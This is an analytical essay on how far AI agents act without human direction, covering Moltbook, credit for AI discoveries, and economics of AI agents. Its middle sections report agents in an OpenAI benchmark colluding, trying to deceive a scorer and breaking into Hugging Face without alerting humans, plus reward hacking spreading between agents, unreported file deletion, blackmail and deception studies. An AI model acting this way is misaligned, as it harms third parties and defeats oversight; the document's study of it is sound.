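Even if the method worked perfectly, an account that posts at regular times would still be under some human direction. Regular timing suggests that a schedule triggered each post, but a person normally set that schedule and wrote SOUL.md, the file that defines the agent's personality, interests and boundaries. Someone who writes "you are a prophet who seeks converts" in that file directs what the agent posts the next morning more than someone who prompts an agent at an odd hour and tells it to post something.

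Moltbook's operators also directed the agents through an instruction file that suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". Only about 2.5% of posts closely matched these suggestions, but on average those posts received 4.9 times as many upvotes as other posts.

Ordinary scripts also post at regular intervals. The accounts that Li calls autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that kept to the four-hour minimum between visits could visit only six times a day. Some of these accounts may have run on faster schedules that their owners chose, and others may not have been AI agents. As Wiz pointed out, Moltbook couldn't distinguish an agent from a human with a script.

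Li treats regular timing in the comments as evidence of human manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li first inferred that one person controlled all four, but reported in the paper's second version that their comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator using one template. Either way, someone had probably set up a program and let it run. Li therefore takes regular timing as a sign of autonomy in posts but of human control in comments, which is consistent only if something besides the timing distinguishes the two.

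The evidence about some individual accounts is better. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a blogger's survey of the site's first weekend, describes an agent called Shellraiser that declared itself king and got 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site. A cryptocurrency named after it soon had a nominal value of over $4 million. The blogger is sure that a person orchestrated the campaign. Another account posed as Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, until someone admitted to setting it up. A popular agent called Eudaemon_0 alarmed readers by campaigning for agents to use encrypted messaging that humans couldn't read. Its owner had created the messaging app it recommended.

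The case of Crustafarianism is less clear. Its founding account had very irregular timing, and Li thought the announcement ("63 Prophet seats remain") read like human comedy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the agent's owner called the religion "self organizing" and said it happened "while I slept". The blogger suspected human intervention because agents on the site were much better at founding things than at continuing them. Even if the owner is telling the truth, they could have written the personality file that made a religion likely.

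### A society of agents or of their operators

Some researchers took Moltbook's posts as the agents' own work. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a platform with "no human users in the interaction loop". In *Agents in the Wild*, a study presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, Zhang, Mei and colleagues write that humans could not post directly, but Wiz had shown that they could.

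In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues followed 27,269 agents for nine days. The abstract says that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days, but that their interaction was "structurally hollow". Only 4.1% of their connections were mutual, 88.8% of comments were shallow, and the agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted least. Li found that only 1.09% of connections were mutual, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks, and that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment.

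The second set of findings makes the first hard to accept as stated. A religion or a government consists largely of members responding to one another over time. If an agent posts a constitution and hardly anyone replies, the agents have not formed a government, even if no person wrote any of the text.

Astral Codex Ten suggests testing such claims by asking whether a post has real causes and real effects outside the forum, which does not require settling whether the agents really believe anything. If an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it is working on one and whether it avoids such work the next time it has a choice. If a religion forbids using tools on the Sabbath, one can check whether its members stop using tools in their ordinary jobs. One agent thanked another for advice and said it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs,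 which no agent of the time could have done. Three agents planned a strike for 1 March, and the blogger said that even a small one would count as a real effect.

The content of the posts may also have come from the models' training rather than from the owners or from interaction. The blogger observes that AI systems with no task keep founding religions, usually with flowery language about light and awakening. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the broader behaviour in their training data. Li argues that the first post about consciousness, which discussed error correction in quantum computing and neuroscience, was too sophisticated to be anything but careful human composition, but language models write such essays easily. If a model wrote this one, the owner might have contributed little, though people would still be behind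 it indirectly, because the developer's training made such essays likely.

Li also claims to show that human influence fades as agents reply to one another. In threads that irregular accounts started, the average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in the replies and 16 in the replies to those. Li fitted a curve to these word counts and concluded that human influence halves about every 0.58 steps. But the curve measures only length, and replies are shorter than opening posts on most forums, so it doesn't show whether a person's ideas survived in the replies.

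*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for calling a group of agents a society. Each agent must pursue its own objective or its user's, even when this conflicts with others. The platform must have shared rules. The agents must be "the primary locus of decision-making", although people may give them high-level goals. Finally, many agents must interact over a sustained period and produce patterns that no individual agent explains. The paper argues that no existing system meets all four conditions.

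Their third condition bears most directly on Moltbook. They write that a collection of agents with little autonomy may be a society of the agents' operators. Their example is trading programs, which interact in large numbers and pursue profit under strict rules, but carry out strategies that people wrote beforehand. Any social patterns among the programs therefore belong to the trading firms.

This describes the promotional side of Moltbook well, since owners who used agents to push rival cryptocurrencies were competing with one another. It describes the rest of the site less well. A trading firm knows that it is competing with other firms and adjusts its strategy when they adjust theirs, but many of Moltbook's owners may have written a personality file, connected an agent and never learned which other agents it answered. These owners gave the agents their starting points but didn't interact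 with one another. The missing replies suggest that the agents didn't interact much either, so much of the site may not have been a society of owners or of agents.

### Who found the enzyme system?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude agents had found a group of enzymes and DNA repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The system they found is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that an agent spotted the repeats by eye.

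News organisations divided the credit differently. Reuters credited Claude with helping in its headline, *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian magazine's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", after researchers prompted around 950 agents to search a massive DNA database.

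Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, then called the result "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, Hunt (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The team had shared that work with Claude while using the model. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

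There are at least three possible explanations for the match. The first is that Claude had absorbed the Copenhagen work. Anthropic denies this, saying it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and its biology team couldn't access them, as The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article reprinted from The New York Times. The second is coincidence, since two groups searching large collections of DNA for unusual enzymes may well notice the same oddity. The third, Mestre's, is that people with a good idea of where to look pointed the agents there.

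Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) treats the affair mainly as a dispute about priority, but Mestre's claim to have been first doesn't by itself support his view about guidance. An AI agent could rediscover something without any human help or find something new under close supervision. Both Mestre and Anthropic, which sells Claude, also have an interest in the outcome.

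Hunt says about 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours. That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, too many for a small team to have supervised step by step, so any substantial guidance probably came before or after the search. Beforehand, someone could have chosen the database, the family of enzymes and the features that would count as unusual. A biologist who tells agents to look for strange repeats beside reverse transcriptases has already done much of the thinking, even if the instruction is a single "high-level" sentence. Afterwards, someone could have picked this result out of hundreds of less interesting ones.

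Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the instructions the agents received, any earlier searches that found nothing, and the full list of candidates the team chose from. Readers could then compare what people specified with what the agents added. Without these records, the same search could be described as having "only high-level direction" or "more guidance than suggested".

### A proof with a named guide

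Google DeepMind handled credit differently when it posted two mathematics papers on 2 and 3 December 2026. The longer one proves a case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems that include the square root of a negative number. For each such system, the class group measures how badly it fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted how many elements of this group, on average, give the identity (the element that acts like the number 1) when raised to the power of a given prime. For the prime 5, the average is exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the case for 3 in 1971 but had been unable to prove the case for 5.

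Teams of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 produced the proof. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) adds that Pagano, an assistant professor at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind, was the only human collaborator. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026) reports that, according to the papers, one of the two agent systems, Cogentic, generated the arguments. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

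DeepMind said that Pagano guided the agents, so nobody had to infer it later. But "guided" could mean that Pagano suggested the central idea, or mostly told the agents which of their own attempts looked promising. Readers would need to see the exchanges between Pagano and the agents to know how much the guidance mattered.

It was also easier to describe who did what than in the biology case. Cohen and Lenstra had set the goal four decades earlier, precisely enough for a computer to recognise a correct answer, so the agents could contribute only to how it was reached. The search for enzymes had no such target, and a large part of the discovery was deciding that a pattern was worth noticing. Whether a person or an agent made that decision matters more in the enzyme search, and is harder to find out afterwards.

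It can be unclear who should get the credit even when everyone involved is named. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to the news feed AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have posted a proof in Lean, but the institute hasn't decided on Alpöge's claim and is unsure who would receive the money because its prize rules predate AI.

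## Do AI agents do things that nobody directed?

The disputes over Moltbook and the enzyme search were about how much people had contributed to work that seemed to be the agents' own. In July 2026, during a test, hundreds of AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. No person had asked the agents to do this, and their instructions ruled it out. If people indirectly direct everything a machine does, it should be possible to identify that direction in this case.

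### The attack on Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the independent evaluator, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used.

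OpenAI could remove non-public information from the three investigators' report, though they say it made no important cuts beyond those they note. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and they had agreed not to examine how its training had led to the behaviour. There was far too much material for them to read, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and couldn't rule out that the agents had misled them.

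From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. This is impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the targets. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a request for help there, and others soon answered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that were running out of budget to risk their own tasks on experiments that might help the rest.

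The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into the targets. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working credentials left exposed online. By the next day, agents had got deep into the company's systems, and about 700 eventually took part.

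Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer's code or in access to the scorer. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts. The agents attacked another company to deal with such a scorer, but they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

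Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the user had not authorised the attack. One continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. A third was deeply involved in the attack but vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

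### Who directed what

OpenAI's researchers gave the agents the goal of getting into a target program through a specified flaw. The agents chose the intermediate goals themselves, since nobody had told them to contact one another, deceive the scorer or look for anything at Hugging Face.

The agents also chose their methods, although many followed another agent's lead. Of the 100 agents that the investigators classified, 25 joined partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were taking on a share of the work. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated other agents' messages as legitimate instructions.

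OpenAI gave the agents their tools, access to the shared store and, in some cases, enough computing budget to run for days. For the test, it also switched off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's help with hacking. But the agents obtained access to Hugging Face themselves. In the hotel example and, reportedly, at Amazon, people had granted the access that the agent misused. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence than either of those cases against the view that machines only carry out human direction, because the agents acquired much of the power they used.

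OpenAI had the right to stop its agents at any time, and it had some warning. On 26 June, agents had gained administrator control of the shared store, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were leaving each other messages again.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, so it's unclear how much earlier its staff could have intervened. California has sued OpenAI over the attack.

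### Foreseeable design or the machines' own choice

On one reading, the attack was a predictable result of what people built. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) takes this view of an earlier experiment, in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to beat a chess engine that was too strong for it. In 88% of its runs, o3 hacked the game. Ward writes that "Nothing malfunctioned", because the model pursued its given objective by a route that people had left open by mistake.

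In ExploitGym, OpenAI took models that were good at hacking, gave many of them impossible tasks, and ran thousands of them side by side around a store that other agents had abused two weeks earlier. Anyone who knew this could have expected some of them to cheat.

On the other reading, the agents chose methods their developer didn't want. Their instructions were to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond it. Even people who study such risks didn't expect what happened, and one of the investigators published a personal essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

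Both readings can be true because they explain different things. Suppose a manager sets sales targets that nobody can meet honestly and checks only the totals. Some staff will probably fake sales, and the manager is at fault for making this likely. But the staff still decided to fake the sales and chose which customers to invent. Similarly, OpenAI's design explains why some kind of cheating was likely. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in particular also depended on their mistaken belief about the scorer and the messages they exchanged, and no human decision accounts for either.

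The tool theorists can therefore still claim that people are responsible for releasing a machine that can do harm, and that every cause of the attack leads back to something people built. But they can't show that a person directed the attack, unless "directed" only means "made possible".

The attack was one of several. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists incidents at the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which AI systems took unsanctioned action after being asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" in the institute's own tests. In all these cases, people had asked the models to hack something, but not the victims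 they attacked. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how agents behave when doing someone's accounts.

### How cheating spreads between agents

It is hard to tell from an incident which part of the set-up caused the agent's behavior, because nobody reran it with one thing changed. Vaid (2026) made such comparisons in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

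About 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The cheats in this experiment came from live teammates, so part of the gap may be because some problems were easier to cheat on.

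Other experiments avoided this difficulty by planting the cheat in the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the OpenAI model that Vaid used most, from 9% to 86% in an older one, and from 17% to 58% in a third.

The first of these models cheated in 44% of cases even before it saw a cheat, compared with the 7% found earlier. Most of the difference is probably due to one sentence, which told the agents that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Someone writing a sentence like that in a real company may think of it as a neutral description of the process. But it changes what the agents do, even though it doesn't tell them to cheat and the instructions still forbid it.

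Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and a rejected one may still show them how.

Warnings from honest agents prevented more cheating when they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 if they received one and 2 if they received two. Once the cheat was accepted in the record, 82% cheated despite a warning.

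Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which Vaid had planted a single cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Similarly, the agent that continued the Hugging Face attack did so because its peers were doing it. In both cases, some agents picked up the behaviour from other agents, so looking for a person who instructed each one would miss how it spread.

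The experiments are limited evidence about agents in general. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

### What differences between models show

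The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, someone asks the agent to free up space in shared storage. Faisal describes a run in which the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

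| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The models faced the same scenarios, so most of the gap must come from differences between the models, and therefore from how their developers made them. Google produced one model that cheated in 8.0% of runs and another that cheated in 62.8%.

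So developers have a lot of influence over how often their agents cheat, whether or not they use it deliberately. This supports the first reading of the Hugging Face attack, because a developer that could have trained a more rule-abiding model can't treat cheating as outside its control. But influencing how often agents cheat is different from directing them to cheat. A driving school that halves its pupils' accidents by teaching them better hasn't directed the accidents that remain. Presumably nobody at Google wanted an agent that cheats in most of its runs.

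How often a model misbehaves in one test may not predict how often it does in another. In the AI Security Institute's simulated cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra with its filters off made unsanctioned attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. Astra is an earlier version of the model that did best in Gray Swan's tests. Vaid also cites research in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, the opposite of Vaid's own result.

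Deployers also have some influence through the instructions they write. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. In the strictest set, he listed what the models must not do and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. Forbidding something therefore makes agents less likely to do it on average, but doesn't guarantee that a given agent won't.

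Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say which part of training made its agents behave as they did in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether its behaviour changes. This could show whether OpenAI had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and how easily it could have found out.

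### The danger of reading in intentions

Saying that an agent "wanted" to fool a scorer is open to an old objection, that observers read too much into behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later studied hours of video of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

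Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that AI researchers often prompt the behaviour they report. In one study, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee over an affair, but the scenario had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In another, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers, and it did. OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to deceive a gig worker into solving an online puzzle for it, but a researcher had suggested the gig-work site and did the browsing. In such cases, the simplest explanation may be that the model was following instructions.

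They also complain that many studies rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions, or use words such as "pretending" and "willing" that the results don't justify. They compare a language model to an actor, whose behaviour as a gangster on stage is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home.

The complaint about contrived stories applies less to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody wrote a script that hinted at breaking into the company, and the user's instructions ruled it out. The company was also real, so the attack would matter to it even if the AI was playing a role.

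But as in the blackmail story, many of the agents in ExploitGym had no honest way to succeed, although this time nobody had arranged that to provoke them. The attack therefore doesn't show what the same agents would do with tasks they could complete. Some agents that joined late were carrying out assignments from other agents, so following instructions may also explain part of what happened, though not why the first agents started.

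The warning about anecdotes still applies because Wijk and colleagues studied only one incident, though they counted what the agents did, which is much better than picking out a few alarming quotations. About 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents used the message board, but many of the others may never have found it. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% joined in. A company can't use either figure to estimate how often its own agents will break the rules.

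Researchers have since done more to meet the demand for control conditions. Vaid showed different agents the same cheat and changed only the label, and Kouremetis changed only the instructions. The AI Security Institute has measured cheating in evaluations where it did not prompt any model to cheat. It counted only actions that went outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited.

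The objection to mental language is the strongest. The investigators based their claims about motives on the agents' written reasoning, which may only partly reflect how a model arrives at its output. An AI model classified that reasoning, and the investigators found that it often adopted the agent's viewpoint. Vaid trusts the label experiments more than what agents wrote about their reasons. An agent writing "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board is poor evidence that it felt excitement, and talk of helping "peers" is poor evidence of loyalty.

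We can still say that the agents pursued a goal, in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance, because assuming they had one predicts what they did. The agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments also sent other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the ExploitGym targets. When they found none, it largely dropped the attack. We would expect this of a system trying to pass its test, whether or not it felt disappointed.

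Some evidence also comes from people who weren't testing agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated nearly four in five as minor or negligible. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is. But most of these users were presumably trying to get work done and had no reason to write a scenario that would tempt an agent to misbehave.

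## Are AI systems economic actors or instruments of firms?

Businesses use AI agents to buy, sell and do work they once paid people to do, and writers on economics describe this in two ways. Some describe the agents as actors that trade, negotiate and replace workers. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that they become "genuine economic peers to humans", with their own cryptocurrency wallets, identities independent of any human operator, and the power to make binding agreements. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) holds that general principles, such as responding to incentives, "apply equally" to AI agents. Others describe firms as the actors, which choose to automate and own or rent AI as capital, as they would a lathe. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that economists have mostly written about AI in this second way.

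*Dr. AGENTONOMICS* (2026) describes AI agents as both actors and instruments. It gives an AI agent "an economic existence of its own", but also describes people designing, building, operating, owning and transferring it. If such an agent sells $500 of illustrations, the money belongs to its owner. A wallet in the agent's name wouldn't change that as long as the owner held the password or could switch the agent off. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts that AI agents will pay one another for resources on behalf of the organisations they work for, in markets whose rules are for people to design.

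### Principal–agent theory

Economists have a standard theory of what happens when one person acts for another. In it, a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's, and the principal can't see everything the agent does.

Suppose a manufacturer hires a salesman. Working hard on a customer raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 90%, but the salesman would give up $200 to avoid the effort. A sale earns the manufacturer $5,000, so the effort is worth $2,000 on average (40% of $5,000), far more than $200. But the manufacturer sees only whether the customer buys, which isn't a reliable sign of effort, since some customers need little persuasion and others refuse despite it. On a fixed salary, the salesman gains nothing by trying. A commission of more than $500 per sale makes the effort worthwhile for him, because 40% of $500 is $200.

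A commission makes the salesman's income depend partly on luck, and most people want higher pay in return for that risk. He may also push customers into buying things they will regret, since the manufacturer rewards sales rather than satisfied customers. No contract can specify the right conduct for every situation.

This last problem carries over to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh compare the rewards a developer sets in training to an incomplete contract. A developer that rewards code for passing tests may get code rigged to pass them, much as the manufacturer gets pushy selling. Hidden action carries over too, because a manager whose AI agent makes four hundred tool calls overnight may read only its summary. And although developers build AI agents to optimise something, Hadfield and Koh write that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a model trained to write insecure code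 that suggested hiring an assassin when a user described trouble with a spouse.

The theory's usual remedies work less well for AI agents. A commission motivates a salesman because he can keep and spend it, but an AI agent owns no income. A user can promise the agent 10% of the profits in a prompt, and the promise may change its output, but nobody will have to pay. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models made choices much like those of textbook consumers, along with research questioning whether the models' preferences are stable. An AI agent also can't be sued, so the threat of damages doesn't deter it. For damages to work as a deterrent, the law would have to let AI agents hold assets that a court could seize.

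A salesman can turn down a job, so a manufacturer must offer him terms at least as good as his alternatives. An AI agent has no other offers and did not negotiate a contract. Its developer also shapes its aims before it starts work, whereas an employer has to take a salesman's dislike of effort as given. Hadfield and Koh suggest that developers can design AI agents not to shirk.

An AI agent that never shirks can still depart from its instructions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Principal–agent theory describes this problem well, but OpenAI couldn't have prevented it with financial incentives. Developers and deployers have to rely on training, testing and permissions instead.

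The theory fits the companies around an AI agent better than it fits the agent itself. A firm that rents an AI agent can't observe how the developer trained it. Unlike the agent, the developer has its own income, can be sued, and agreed to a contract. Its interests may also differ from the customer's. For example, a developer that charges by the amount of text the model processes earns more when the agent takes unnecessary steps.

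### AI agents as traders

Even if they are instruments, AI agents can affect markets in ways that a lathe can't. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence of collusion from Germany, where petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017. If two stations' programs reach a high price this way, the owners haven't agreed to fix prices. But both owners chose the software and collect the extra profit, so calling the programs the market's actors would leave out the people with the most reason to keep using them.

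The economist Thomas Schelling observed that it can help to send a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. Users may be able to choose an AI agent's temperament, whereas a human negotiator already has his own. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $120 for a bicycle and its owner would accept $100. The buyer tells her AI agent to refuse anything above $105, and the seller tells his to refuse anything below $115. These limits prevent a deal that would have left the two people better off by $20 in total. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a "race to the bottom" if people can adjust their AI agents' preferences freely.

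In these cases, people send AI agents into an existing market. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, tested whether agents would form economic relations without being assigned roles as buyers and sellers. Each of their 24 main simulations put six identical agents, running on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a world that lasted 25 days. The designers did not prescribe the agents' strategies, but they did build much of the economy.

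| Part of the economy | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|
| Money | 38 units of "energy" for each AI agent at the start |
| Living costs | 3 units a day, plus 0.08 for each call to the model |
| Work | Three cybersecurity puzzles a day, paying 14, 22 and 34 units |
| Payments | A tool for transferring energy to another AI agent |
| Politics | Elections; in most worlds, the winner assigned the puzzles |
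| Bankruptcy | An AI agent that reaches zero energy drops out for good |

Six AI agents had only three puzzles a day among them, and an agent that earned nothing would run out of energy within 13 days. In the 12 worlds of the main comparison, the agents made 86 transfers, including gifts that kept other agents from running out of energy and loans that the borrowers repaid. Some candidates offered work in return for votes. One promised a puzzle to a supporter but gave the work to others after winning, and later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

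Nobody had told the agents to lend or to trade votes, so Zhang and Shang have some basis for saying that these relations emerged. But the models had learned from human writing, which is full of loans and election promises, and the agents' behaviour depended heavily on the designers' rules. When the designers removed the consequences of running out of energy in four worlds, the number of transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in matched worlds. The two worlds running on GPT accounted for 39 of the 40 transfers in that difference, so the choice of model also mattered. Deleting the instruction to survive while keeping the consequences of running out of energy changed little.

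Zhang and Shang also ran one world without paid work, where the agents made no transfers. They infer that communication, elections and a payment tool weren't enough to produce trade. This is weak evidence, because two of the 12 worlds with paid work had no transfers either. The agents in the world without paid work also still had energy when they dropped out. They dropped out because they had used up a separate allowance of model calls, so gifts of energy might not have helped them.

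### Autonomy as a cost decision

In a real company, managers decide how often someone checks an AI agent's work. Checking pays if

*share of errors caught × error rate × loss per error > cost of the check.*

Suppose an AI agent settles insurance claims and gets 2% of them wrong, at a loss of $1,000 each. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and each review costs $10. Reviewing a claim saves 0.8 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $16 on average, which is more than it costs. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, review saves only $8 per claim, so the firm stops reviewing and the AI agent settles claims alone.

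More errors may then reach customers even though the AI agent makes fewer. Out of 10,000 claims, the old model made 200 errors and reviewers missed 40. The new model makes 100, and all of them reach customers because nobody reviews its work. Ending the reviews is still reasonable by the firm's own accounts, since the combined cost of reviews and errors falls from $140,000 to $100,000.

The decision is harder to defend if other people bear part of the loss. If customers absorb half of it, review saves the firm only 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8 per claim, less than the $10 it costs, so the firm stops checking even at the 2% error rate. Society would still gain $6 from each review, because it prevents $16 of losses. Liability law partly determines how much of the loss the firm bears.

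The share of errors caught can change too. If tired reviewers catch only half of them, review at the 2% error rate saves exactly what it costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Bastani and Cachon finding that motivating effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI gets more reliable. The reviewer is now the agent, as the salesman was earlier. The manager can't easily see whether the reviewer read the claim carefully, and there are few errors to find.

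### Did AI take the jobs?

Employers are the ones who cut jobs, although headlines often say that AI is taking them. The outplacement company Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts November's total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total.

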